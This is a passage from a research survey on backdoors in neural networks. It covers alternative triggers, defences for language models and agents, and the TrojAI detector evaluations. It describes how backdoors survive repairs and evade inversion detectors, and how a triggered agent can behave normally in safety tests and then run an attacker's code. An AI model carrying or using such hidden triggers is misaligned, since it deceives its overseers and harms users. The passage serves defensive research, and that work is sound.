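The mathematical argument concerns the model's internal representations. Take the centre of the representations of pictures with the anchor, and let $\gamma$ be the target class's lead over its closest rival at that point. Let $L$ be the most that any class's score can change per unit of distance. If nearly all pictures with a new trigger lie within a distance $\rho$ of the centre, each score changes by at most $L\rho$, and the lead shrinks by at most $2L\rho$. The new trigger therefore works on nearly all pictures if

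$$\rho < \frac{\gamma}{2L}$$

This condition doesn't require the two triggers to look alike. It is sufficient but not necessary. Feng and colleagues use it to guide the design without estimating $L$ for a whole network.

The experiments covered five datasets, five networks and three poisoning rates. In all 75 combinations, the family's average ASR was at least 90.0% and less than ten points below the anchor's. On CIFAR-10 at 1% poisoning, the anchor's ASR was 99.5%. The next table shows how well different groups of unseen triggers worked on the same model.

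| Unseen triggers | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Learned to match the anchor inside the attacker's own model | 97.1% |
| Random variations, keeping only those that match the anchor internally | 93.5% |
| Random variations within the same range | 75.0% |
| Variations outside that range | 10.1% |

The last row shows that the model doesn't respond to every disturbance. But the anchor was designed to support a wide family of triggers, and most other attacks lost more of their success in the same kind of test. *Lilith* is therefore evidence of what an attacker can arrange, and an ordinary backdoor may respond to far fewer triggers.

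Backdoored language models also respond to triggers the attacker did not plan. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words made backdoored models give harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

### Trigger collisions

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for alternative triggers in models with ordinary backdoors. They say that two triggers collide if they look different but lead to the same region of the model's internal representations. To find the way to that region, they average the representations of pictures with the planted trigger, $\mu_{\text{trig}}$, and without it, $\mu_{\text{clean}}$, and compute the direction

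$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

Shifting the representations of 100 clean pictures along $d$, by only 60% as much as the real trigger does, raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to about 90%. The researchers then searched for a small change to each picture that both produces the target class and moves the representation along $d$. On CIFAR-10, the search succeeded for 92.4% to 100% of pictures across two networks and four kinds of backdoor. In one model, it succeeded for every picture, while the planted trigger, a warp, worked on only 60.3%.

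They repeated the search after repairing the models with NAD and with BAN, which fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons.

| Backdoor | BAN: planted trigger | BAN: alternatives | NAD: planted trigger | NAD: alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-specific | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

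Both defences nearly eliminated the planted trigger in most cases, but the alternatives still worked on most pictures. It is less clear whether the alternatives used the backdoor. Ordinary image models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes computed to cause a chosen mistake. Abad, Franch and colleagues checked that the planted triggers had no effect on clean models, but they report no search for alternatives on clean models. A plain search for the target class, without $d$, succeeded on at least 97.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures for three of the four backdoors, even with a quarter of the permitted change. It succeeded on only 22.3% for the input-specific backdoor, so the kind of backdoor affects the search, but a comparison with a clean model is still needed.

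The researchers also used the model to compute a separate alternative for each picture, whereas anyone can add an ordinary trigger, such as a white square, to any picture. They left the search for a single alternative that works on many pictures to future work.

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) provides evidence that doesn't depend on adversarial examples. It compares the neurons associated with the backdoor before and after various defences, and finds that they behave similarly even when the planted trigger rarely works any more.

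### What extra triggers give the defender

Trigger inversion can succeed without recovering the planted trigger, because any pattern that activates the backdoor will reveal it. According to *BELT* (2023), ordinary backdoors respond to many "fuzzy" triggers, which are imperfect versions of the planted one that the attacker did not intend, and leading defences rely heavily on finding them. The best evidence for this reliance is that four existing attacks could evade seven defences once the attacker trained the model to ignore fuzzy triggers.

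Inversion results from Lin, Zhao and colleagues fit this explanation. For models trained on squares with at least 40% opacity, Neural Cleanse gave an average anomaly index above 25, far above its threshold. The patterns it recovered averaged between 212 and 405 in size, where 1,024 would cover the whole image, so they were much larger than a small patch. Another inversion method, FeatureRE, consistently classified the model trained on a solid square as clean. The researchers suggest that strong training triggers are harder to recover because fewer variations activate the backdoor.

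They also count it as a success that Neural Cleanse found working patterns for squares with 20% and 30% opacity, even though the planted squares had not worked. Those patterns had a size of about 593, more than half the picture. A clean model would probably yield similar patterns, and the anomaly index was around the threshold.

The attacker can therefore influence how many triggers a model responds to, but both a wide and a narrow range have drawbacks. A wide family of triggers, as in *Lilith*, survives flipping, compression and the blocking of one known pattern, but trigger inversion should have more triggers to find. Feng and colleagues report that five detectors performed poorly, but all five inspect inputs or training data rather than search for a trigger. A narrow backdoor, as in *BELT*, is harder to invert, but changes to the image before it reaches the model should disrupt the backdoor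 more easily.

Input-specific triggers are narrow in their pixels, since a trigger copied from one picture fails on another. But they all have to produce the same target class, so they may have much in common inside the model, and a defence that changes the model's representations could block many at once. Feng and colleagues found that defences of this type suppressed their family of triggers more strongly than defences that clean the inputs, though often with a larger loss of clean accuracy.

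### Whether removing one trigger removes the rest

Removing one trigger sometimes removes others close to it. Neural Cleanse removed most of Wang and colleagues' single-target backdoor by retraining the model with a recovered pattern, which may not have exactly matched the planted square.

This is less likely for triggers that an attacker plants separately. In the models of Li, He and colleagues, images with different triggers often formed separate clusters, even when the triggers shared a target. ANP reduced the attack success rate of the single-pixel trigger to 0% and of the BadNets trigger to 1.1%, but it did not remove the stripe trigger, so the triggers cannot all have depended on the same neurons.

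The evidence on unplanted triggers is mixed. Abad, Franch and colleagues retrained backdoored models on correctly labeled images containing the planted trigger. This reduced the planted trigger's success rate to close to chance, except for input-specific backdoors, but the unplanted triggers often kept working. When they retrained on the unplanted triggers instead, those same triggers still succeeded at least 95.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 for BadNets, Blended and WaNet. They attribute this to a broad backdoor region that survives the loss of any one trigger. Ordinary adversarial examples would give a similar result, because a short round of retraining rarely removes them. To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator would have to run the same search and retraining on a model that never had a backdoor.

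## When the attacker chooses the impact: backdoors in language models

An image classifier with ten classes has only ten possible outputs for a triggered picture. A defender who knows nothing about the trigger can still search for a shortcut into each class in turn, as Neural Cleanse does. A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, picks each token from a vocabulary of 32,000, so the number of possible five-token sequences is

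$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4\times10^{22}$$

A defender who checked a billion of them every second would need about a million years.

Most of these sequences are gibberish, and many of the others are the same refusal in different words. The attacker usually cares about the effect rather than the exact wording, so far fewer impacts are worth searching for. But nobody has a list of them, and a harmful reply can be much longer than five tokens and different for every prompt.

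The trigger might make a model refuse harmless requests, slant what it writes about a company, or comply with dangerous requests it would normally turn down. It might also introduce an error into the model's reasoning or a security hole into the code it writes. If the model is an agent, with access to tools such as a terminal or an email account, the trigger can make it run a command. The attacker can choose a different effect without changing the trigger. The organisers of TrojAI's language-model rounds had to allow for several of these effects.

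Even measuring success becomes harder. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, define the attack success rate with a judge $E$, which reads a reply $y$ and returns 1 if it shows the behaviour that the attacker wanted:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid B(x))}\big[E(y)\big]$$

Here $B(x)$ is the prompt with the trigger and $p$ gives the probability of each reply. Whoever writes $E$ must already know the impact. Researchers know it because they planted the backdoor, but a defender who only suspects that a model has a backdoor doesn't, so they can't compute this number.

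### The same trigger with a different impact

Li and Kim planted the same triggers with different impacts in the same models, so their results show how much the impact matters. In sentiment steering, the model answers a triggered prompt with something like an insult, while in targeted refusal it declines to help. The next table shows the ASR for one trigger, the made-up word "BadMagic", in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

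| Defence | Sentiment steering | Targeted refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 100.0% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 79.6% | 98.5% |
| Storing the weights at 4-bit precision | 77.7% | 93.2% |
| CROW (trains the layers to stay consistent) | 23.9% | 99.0% |
| Fine-Pruning | 2.7% | 83.7% |
| Li and Kim's method | 3.1% | 30.2% |

Fine-Pruning is the best defence against the insult backdoor (first column), but it leaves most of the refusal backdoor working (second column). Someone who tested it only on insults would trust it far too much. The refusal backdoor was stronger to begin with, but that can't account for a gap of 81 points.

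A possible reason is that a chat model can already refuse requests. The attacker only has to connect the trigger to that behaviour, which the defender can't simply delete because the model needs it for other purposes. A well-trained chat model doesn't normally insult users, so a little clean training may be enough to restore its usual tone. Li and Kim don't test this explanation.

### Searching for what backdoors have in common

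Li and Kim's own method is to look for the parts of the model that change whenever somebody plants a backdoor, whatever that backdoor does. They don't try to find the trigger or the impact.

They first looked for where a backdoor is stored. A language model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention module, which moves information between words, and an MLP, which processes the information at each word separately. They poisoned the smaller Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, and then undid some of the resulting changes. The backdoor still worked after they undid the changes to attention, but undoing the changes to the MLPs removed it. This required undoing the MLP changes in at least twelve consecutive blocks, or in four to six if they also undid the attention changes there. Even shuffling the MLP changes between blocks didn't break the backdoor. The link between trigger and behaviour therefore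 exists in many copies, and a defender who prunes a few suspicious parts of the model will leave some of them intact.

To find the copies, the defender makes several pairs of models from the suspicious one. In pair $i$, one model trains on clean data, and the other trains on the same data plus a practice backdoor with a trigger and impact that the defender made up. The difference between their weights is

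$$\Delta_i = \theta_i^{\text{bd}} - \theta_i^{\text{clean}}$$

Both models start with whatever the attacker planted, so the attacker's backdoor largely cancels out, as do the effects of ordinary training. What remains is the effect of learning a backdoor. With $N$ pairs, each channel $j$ (one of the model's internal units) gets the score

$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\|\Delta_{i,j}\| + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<l}\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{l,j})\}$$

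The first term measures how much the practice backdoors change the channel, and the second measures whether they change it in the same direction. The defender resets the highest-scoring 3% of MLP channels in the smaller Llama 2, or 8% in the larger one, then briefly trains the model on 200 clean examples to restore its fluency.

The method also works on an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is trained on top of a fixed model and can be distributed separately. In that case, the defender sets 35 to 40% of the adapter's MLP changes to zero.

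The tests used five attacks, each with a different trigger: "BadMagic", the phrase "Discussing OpenAI", a statement that the year is 2024, a random choice among these three, and a composite trigger. "Highest" is the ASR of the attack that worked best after the defence.

| Model and impact | No defence: average | Whole model: average | Whole model: highest | Adapter: average | Adapter: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
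| 7B, sentiment | 28.2% | 2.1% | 6.5% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| 13B, sentiment | 52.4% | 3.2% | 7.7% | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| 7B, refusal | 82.0% | 6.7% | 8.4% | 10.8% | 13.2% |
| 13B, refusal | 84.8% | 26.5% | 32.3% | 12.9% | 18.2% |

In every row these averages are lower than those of the other defences that Li and Kim tried. The sentiment rows overstate the defence's effect, because the attacks using the year or the random choice of trigger succeeded at most 6.5% of the time even with no defence. Li and Kim report similar trends for a third impact, malicious code, in models built for programming.

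Repairing the smaller model's insult backdoor did little harm to its ordinary abilities. Its average over eight standard tests was 63.5% after the repair, compared with 62.8% before and 66.3% for an unattacked model. The gap was larger in school mathematics, where the repaired model scored 17.6% and the unattacked model 23.0%, though the backdoored model had scored even lower.

The experiments give less support to one part of the explanation. Li and Kim designed the second term of the score to pick out machinery that all backdoors share, but leaving it out made almost no difference. On the smaller model's refusal backdoor, ranking channels by the size of the change alone left an ASR of 10.3%, compared with 10.7% for the full score and 77.0% for direction alone. Using six practice backdoors instead of one lowered the ASR from 40.9% to 10.7%. Channels that change a lot under six different backdoors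 may well be shared machinery, but they could also just be channels that change easily.

A defender who doesn't know the impact would also want to know how different the practice backdoors can be from the real one and still help. In the paper's illustration, the attacker's trigger and all four practice triggers produce an insult. Li and Kim say they vary the behaviours on purpose, but their main results don't include separate figures for practice impacts unlike the attacker's. If practising on insults doesn't help against insecure code, the defender still has to guess the impact. The triggers were also all fixed words or phrases, and none of the attacks was designed to evade this defence.

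Other researchers have had similar ideas. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender plants a known backdoor and then trains it away, hoping this also weakens the unknown one. The defender must again choose what the planted backdoor does. *Backdoor Collapse* reports that known and unknown backdoors cluster together in a model's internal representations, and that a defence based on this cuts the average ASR to 4.41%. *Plato's Form* (2026) builds a "prototype" from pairs of clean and backdoored models. Unlike Li and Kim's, its tests include an adaptive attacker, and it reports a better balance between removing backdoors and keeping the model useful than six other defences.

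### Giving the backdoor a place to go

A developer who controls training can try to decide in advance where in the model a backdoor will end up. The Russian news article *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"; Antipov, 2026) describes a defence from October 2026 that adds several specialised blocks to the model and controls which inputs go to which block. Training steers the malicious behaviour into one block, which the developer switches off before deployment by setting a single control value to zero.

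The idea resembles the side branch that Zhu and colleagues used to absorb backdoors in image classifiers. The developer doesn't have to recognise the trigger in each prompt or retrain the model later. According to Antipov, the researchers tested four families of models, three kinds of attack and two types of task. In most tests the ASR fell from 100% to between 0 and 10%, with little change in the quality of ordinary answers. But an attacker who knows about the defence will choose a setup where it didn't work, and Antipov doesn't describe those. The defence also doesn't protect someone who downloads a finished model.

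Controlling the training can also give a developer false confidence. A developer who suspects that some of the data is poisoned might add a lot of clean data to dilute it. This could backfire, because examples of normal behaviour without the trigger may help the model learn to link the bad behaviour to the trigger. Dilution is a doubtful strategy anyway, because a few poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor.

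### Removing a direction, with and without the trigger

Antipov also describes a defence for adapters that needs no further training. The researchers look for directions in the adapter's weights that carry the influence of the backdoor, and then remove them. If $\Delta W$ is the change that the adapter makes to a weight matrix and $u$ is a direction of length one, the simplest way to do this is

$$\Delta W' = \Delta W - u\,u^{\top}\Delta W$$

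The new matrix's output has no component along $u$ and is otherwise unchanged. Antipov reports that the ASR fell from almost 100% to below 10%, while the model kept its original abilities and what it had gained from the adapter. He gives no breakdown by trigger or impact, so it isn't clear which combinations the figure covers.

The hard part is choosing $u$. A harmless adapter also has strong directions, because teaching a model anything new changes its weights. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tested removing one direction from an adapter that had also learned to start its answers with a fixed heading. The share of answers with the correct heading fell from 100% to 86%, compared with 94% after Fine-Pruning. Scores on arithmetic, logic and coding questions were almost identical to the original model's, so those tests would not have revealed the damage. Removing a direction also harmed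 an adapter with no backdoor, and the paper concludes that defenders should first look for suspicious behaviour instead of treating every adapter this way.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports better results in models that describe pictures. In tests on two sizes of the LLaVA model, removing directions cut the ASR from 100% to at most 1.56%. Clean models performed about as well after the removal, or slightly better. The two papers' results may differ because of what the adapters had learned, since a rigid heading probably depends on very few directions, whereas describing a picture depends on many.

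Some defenders choose the direction by guessing what the impact will probably disturb. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) looks at the refusal direction, which separates requests that a model refuses from those it answers. In Llama 3.1, five backdoored adapters all shifted this direction much more than a clean one did. This is encouraging, but one clean adapter isn't enough to show how much harmless adapters vary. There's also no obvious reason why a backdoor that slants product reviews would have to disturb refusals.

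Finding the direction is much easier if the defender knows the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) tested six attacks on two model families and found that a single direction can represent the backdoor. Its method left a lower ASR than any defence it was compared with, and eliminated the code-injection backdoor entirely. But the backdoor direction overlapped with the refusal directions, so simply deleting it made the model less safe. The method therefore had to edit the weights in a way that protected refusals.

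In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to do without the trigger. They were worried about "abliterated" models, which are open models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a public repository, have this word in their names, mostly uploaded by individuals. Their weights all differ from those of the original models, so a user can't treat a difference as a sign of tampering.

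Harabor and colleagues tested whether activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state while it runs, could disable the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. A vector built from six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models worked no better than random vectors, and no single vector disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A vector built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger.

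This is evidence against the idea that all backdoors share one simple direction that a defender can find by asking general questions. It doesn't contradict Li and Kim's results, because their method changes thousands of separate channels and adapts to each model. Anthropic's questions were also designed for detection, and a direction that reveals a backdoor may not control it. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

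A defender who guesses the impact correctly can still miss it inside the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. Simple classifiers trained to identify the language from the model's internal state still labeled it as English well into the later layers, so a monitor that looked for signs of French in the middle of the network would have found none.

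Detection may be a more realistic aim than reconstruction. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of methods on attacks with different mechanisms and objectives, including one designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none could reliably reveal the backdoor itself. A warning is enough for a buyer who can choose another model, but a company that has to find out what its model has already done needs to identify the backdoor.

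### When the impact is a wrong step in the reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and an attacker can target that text. *Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) proposes a defence against attacks in which a trigger makes the model add a bad step to an otherwise sensible solution, such as multiplying the correct result by some number. Because the final answer then follows from the reasoning, an earlier defence that looks for contradictions between the two misses the attack.

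Truong and Le train the model to notice triggers. They insert phrases into ordinary questions, including odd symbols, strange expressions and everyday remarks such as "What do you think?", and have a clean model write answers that point out the phrase but otherwise ignore it. The protected model first learns to imitate these answers. In a second round, it learns to prefer them to answers with the bad step and, when the question is clean, to prefer a normal answer to a false alarm. The training also covers attacks that put poisoned examples into the prompt. Repairing the model's weights would not stop these attacks, because the weights are already clean.

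They report that the protection carries over well to tasks and subject areas that were not in the training data. This is useful evidence, because a defender can't train on every task. But these tasks all have the same kind of impact, a faulty step that leads to a wrong answer, so the result doesn't show that the training would help against slanted news summaries or unsafe tool calls.

The defence also depends on the trigger looking like an addition to the question, so it has no phrase to ignore when the trigger is a writing style. For example, *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoors triggered by rewriting the whole prompt in exaggerated Gen Z slang. Truong and Le argue that false alarms do no harm, since the ignored phrase has no bearing on the correct answer. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but in an ordinary request, an odd phrase can be the part the user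 cares about most.

### What a triggered agent can do

Once a model can act, a wrong output may do damage before anyone reads it. Microsoft published two pieces of work on such agents in November 2026. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

The other, called Lazarus, requires no training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changes to fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent into one that carries out an attacker's command. In an example from Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), a change of date activates the backdoor during a routine task, and the agent downloads and runs the attacker's code with whatever permissions it already has. Before the backdoor is activated,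 the agent behaves normally, including in standard safety tests. The attacker needs to be able to alter the stored model, for instance through a compromised account, so a company's own models are exposed as well as those it downloads. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

Advanced AI agents can find such edits when asked to inspect the weights, but reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison. Pogorelec explains that ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights a little, while implanted neurons appear as large changes in a few places. Checking for concentrated changes also assumes that the attacker changed only a few places. Li and Kim found that poisoned training spreads a backdoor over many blocks, so this check would probably miss it. A user of an abliterated model would also have trouble telling either kind of change from the abliteration itself.

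### Limiting the damage without finding the trigger

A defender can also accept that the model may have a backdoor and restrict what it can do. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, restricting their outgoing network traffic, and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions. Blocking an agent's access to the attacker's server prevents it from downloading anything from there, whether the trigger is a date, a word or a style of writing.

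This avoids much of the attacker's advantage. A command has to pass through software outside the model before it takes effect, and the defender writes the rules for that software, so the defender doesn't have to search $10^{22}$ sequences. The threat range is then a list of permitted actions. An adaptive attacker can study the rules but can't change them by choosing a cleverer trigger.

The rules are harder to write than the list suggests. An agent that handles customer complaints may need to read the customer database and send emails. Both actions are routine, but together they let the agent send the database to a stranger. A rule applied to each action separately won't prevent this, and a rule that forbids the combination may stop the agent from doing its job.

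Permissions also don't help when the harm is in the text. A slanted summary or a false step in a calculation reaches the reader without any tool call. Insecure code is a middle case, because permissions could stop a model from writing code, but a coding agent needs that permission. Running the code in an isolated environment protects the developer's machine, but a security hole does its damage after the company releases the program. A reviewer has to notice the hole, whether it came from a backdoor or an honest mistake.

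Permissions also cannot make an agent act. If a trigger makes a security agent ignore a break-in, there is no forbidden action to block. The defender would need a second system to detect the omission, and if that system is built on the same model, it may have the same backdoor.

Human approval has a related weakness. The reviewer usually decides based on the agent's own explanation, and Truong and Le's attacks show that a backdoored model can give a coherent explanation for a wrong result. Approval works best when the reviewer can check the action itself, such as the address a file is being sent to, without relying on the agent's explanation.

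## The TrojAI programme: detectors tested on thousands of unseen models

A buyer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can restrict the model's permissions as a precaution. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set out to learn how often a buyer could detect a backdoor. In its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020, teams from universities and companies built detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran them on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

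### How a round worked

The organisers trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half of them.

| Kind of model | Number |
|---|---|
| Text (sentiment, names, question answering) | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6,790 |
| Cyber security, mostly malware detection | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,912 |
| Object detection | 918 |
| Large language models | 194 |

The reinforcement-learning models are agents that learn from rewards, for instance to cross a grid without stepping into lava. Large language models cost far more to make, so they make up only 1% of the total.

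For each round, the organisers published some of the models, labelled as clean or backdoored, and kept the rest secret. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package, which NIST ran on a machine with no internet connection. The detector had to output the probability that each hidden model contained a backdoor. Nobody on the team could examine the hidden models by hand. The organisers also kept a second hidden set, the holdout models, to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the first set through repeated submissions.

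The published models gave the teams labelled examples of the attacker's work, which a real buyer lacks. The first rounds had about 1,000 of them. The organisers later published far fewer, in some cases only one clean model and one backdoored one, to push the teams towards detectors that needed fewer examples.

The main score was ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a detector gives model $M$ the suspicion score $s(M)$, then

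$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Pr[\,s(M_{\text{backdoored}})>s(M_{\text{clean}})\,]$$

for one backdoored and one clean model picked at random, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

The early rounds used cross-entropy instead, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. The penalty for giving a clean model a 99.9% chance of a backdoor is 6.9, compared with 2.3 for giving it a 90% chance. Teams therefore spent much of their effort adjusting their detectors' confidence. In one round, the submission with the best cross-entropy output only 0 or 0.92. The same team had another detector that was better at separating clean models from backdoored ones, with an AUC of 0.992 instead of 0.958, but its cross-entropy was worse.

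### Reading the weights

Two approaches lasted through the programme. Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in the model's weights, without running the model.

In the truck example, the last layer of the classifier has one row of weights for each class, and multiplies each row by the picture's features to get that class's score. In most networks these features can't be negative. The truck row has to give a high score to real trucks, and also to birds, dogs and ships with a white square, so it tends to have large positive weights. A team at the University of California, San Diego, adds up the weights in each row and tests whether one sum is an outlier. Like the outlier test in Neural Cleanse, this assumes a single target class, so an attack with ten targets should get past it.

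Most weight detectors are less specific. A team at the International Computer Science Institute computes statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the extremes and the singular values (which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions). It trains a second classifier on these statistics to separate clean models from backdoored ones. In six of the seven rounds for which the team gives results, checking all the models took less than 50 minutes.

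Another method feeds individual weights into a linear classifier. The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so even if two networks behave identically, the same position in each may hold unrelated weights. Sorting each layer's weights by value helps if the models started from different random weights. It raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten-digit classifiers from a separate detection challenge. But when models all start from the same pretrained network, their neurons stay roughly in place and sorting discards useful information. For one type of network in a TrojAI traffic-sign round, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. A defender therefore has to know something about how the supplier made the model, as well as about the attack.

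With the dataset and trigger held fixed, weight analysis became less accurate as network size increased. A large network has more capacity than its task needs, and many small changes spread across it can add up to a working backdoor. Accuracy may also have fallen because a larger network gives the detector more numbers to consider, so the detector needs more labelled models to learn from.

### Reconstructing the trigger

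The other approach was trigger inversion, the method behind Neural Cleanse. It can give the defender a working trigger as evidence, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. Its main drawback is that it is slow. Object detectors have many boxes and pairs of classes to search, and existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes. A Purdue University team cut this to a few hundred seconds by starting with every box and then concentrating on the most promising ones.

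Text causes a different difficulty. A search can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't make a word slightly more like another word. The Purdue team's solution was to replace the unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary. If $e_i$ is the model's numerical representation of word $i$, the mixture is

$$e=\sum_i p_i e_i, \qquad p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}$$

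The search adjusts the numbers $z_i$ while gradually lowering $T$. When $T$ is high, the mixture contains some of every word and is easy to adjust. As $T$ falls, nearly all the weight shifts to one word, which is the candidate trigger.

In each of the first nine rounds, up to January 2022, the best inversion method had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.95. The table gives the best AUC for each approach in several later rounds that have results for both.

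| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Traffic signs, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Neither approach is better in every round. The first object-detection round used one dataset and two network designs, which suited a classifier trained on labelled models. The second used several datasets and three designs, and the linear method's score fell from 0.96 to about 0.5. Inversion's score fell only a little, probably because it tests each model separately and depends less on resemblance to earlier ones.

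Inversion depends instead on the trigger being small and consistent, and it works less well when several triggers share a target. Some of the programme's researchers designed GRASP, an attack that, like BELT, makes the backdoor less tolerant of changes to its trigger. GRASP evaded gradient-based inversion methods.

### From a fixed reply to a changing one

If a backdoor makes a language model give one fixed reply, the defender can find that reply without searching every possible sequence of tokens. In a model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence, each token of the sentence strongly predicts the next, and the Purdue team's BAIT uses this. It adds a candidate first token after several ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same words each time, with high probability. For Llama 2, this means trying 32,000 first tokens. BAIT needs neither the trigger nor the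 model's weights, and it had a perfect AUC in the April 2024 round.

The organisers had noticed the same weakness. In that round, a model that had learned the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete it when given the first word, so they designed a different kind of backdoor. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but the model now answered the user's question correctly and then added an advertisement for an invented product. The advertisement was different each time and often related to the question.

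In the October 2024 round, which tested models trained to follow instructions, every submitted detector had an AUC below 0.6. The change in impact is a likely reason, since BAIT can't find a fixed sentence if the reply keeps changing. The models may also have been harder to check. Reese and colleagues don't give results that separate the two explanations.

### What the good detectors missed

An AUC is an average over the organisers' mixture of backdoors, so a detector can have a high AUC and still miss nearly every backdoor of one type. NIST researchers looked for such gaps in each round's better detectors, usually those with an AUC of at least 0.85. The next table shows some of the largest gaps.

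| Round | Type of backdoor | Correct on these | Correct on all other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in text, May 2021 | One kind of single-word trigger | 47% | 90% |
| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | Phrase trigger, in models that label names | 32% | 86% |
| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | Phrase trigger, in sentiment models | 66% | 85% |
| Object detection, August 2022 | Changes an object's label | 67% | 89% |

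Every model in the third column has a backdoor, so the figure is the share that the detectors caught. The 25 detectors behind the second row had an average AUC of 0.88 but missed two thirds of the models with that trigger, so an attacker who knew this would use only that trigger. The last column also includes clean models and other backdoors, so the difference between the two columns isn't due to the trigger alone.

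Trigger type also affected detection in a way the organisers didn't expect. They had introduced colour filters, such as a sepia tone over the whole picture, to make detection harder, because many detectors search for a small patch. But in the traffic-sign round of September 2022, detection accuracy was more than 20% lower for models backdoored with small coloured polygons than for those backdoored with filters. As in the experiments by Abad and colleagues, nobody could have reliably ranked the triggers by difficulty in advance.

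### From one round to the next

NIST tested how far the detectors had specialised by running those from each of three traffic-sign rounds on the models from the other two. All three rounds used the same task and similar pictures, but the organisers had changed the backdoors and other details.

The detectors often did well only on models from the round they were built for. One team's entry for December 2020 was among the best on that round's models but poor on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's detectors for February 2021 did not work well on models from the earlier rounds. A group that included Purdue had the most encouraging results. By the February 2021 round, some of its detectors worked on all three sets of models, though less well on the December 2020 set. The group had seen all three kinds of model by then, so the result shows that one detector can cover several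 known attacks but doesn't show that it can handle an unknown one.

The researchers also checked for overfitting, which means learning peculiarities of the training models. Several of the Purdue group's early entries for February 2021 scored very well on the published models and badly on the hidden ones. A later entry did worse on the published models but well enough on the hidden ones to pass the round. The detectors did about as well on the holdout models as on the test models, so there was no sign that teams had extracted information about the hidden models by submitting repeatedly.

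A few detectors did transfer without adjustment. SRI International, a research institute, built one for agents that cross a grid of lava. It measures how each part of the agent's view affects its choices, because an agent that has learned to walk into lava when it sees the trigger tends to treat lava as less of a danger even when the trigger is absent. Its AUC was 0.99 on the original grid and 0.98 on one with randomly placed lava and a different trigger. However, the backdoors had the same impact in both rounds, and the detector looks for signs of that impact. Moving a detector to another kind of data, such as from pictures to text, took the teams a lot of work even when the idea stayed the same.

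### Combining detectors

If different detectors make different mistakes, a defender could run several and combine their scores. NIST researchers tried this with LASSO, a weighted sum that drops detectors which add little, and with a support vector machine, which keeps them all. Both methods beat every individual detector on the test models in each of the first four image rounds. The holdout models are a stricter test, because the researchers had chosen the detectors by their results on the test models. The next table gives the cross-entropy on the holdout models, where lower is better and predicting 50% for every model scores about 0.69.

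| Round | Best single detector | LASSO | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| August 2020 | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| December 2020 | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| February 2021 | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |

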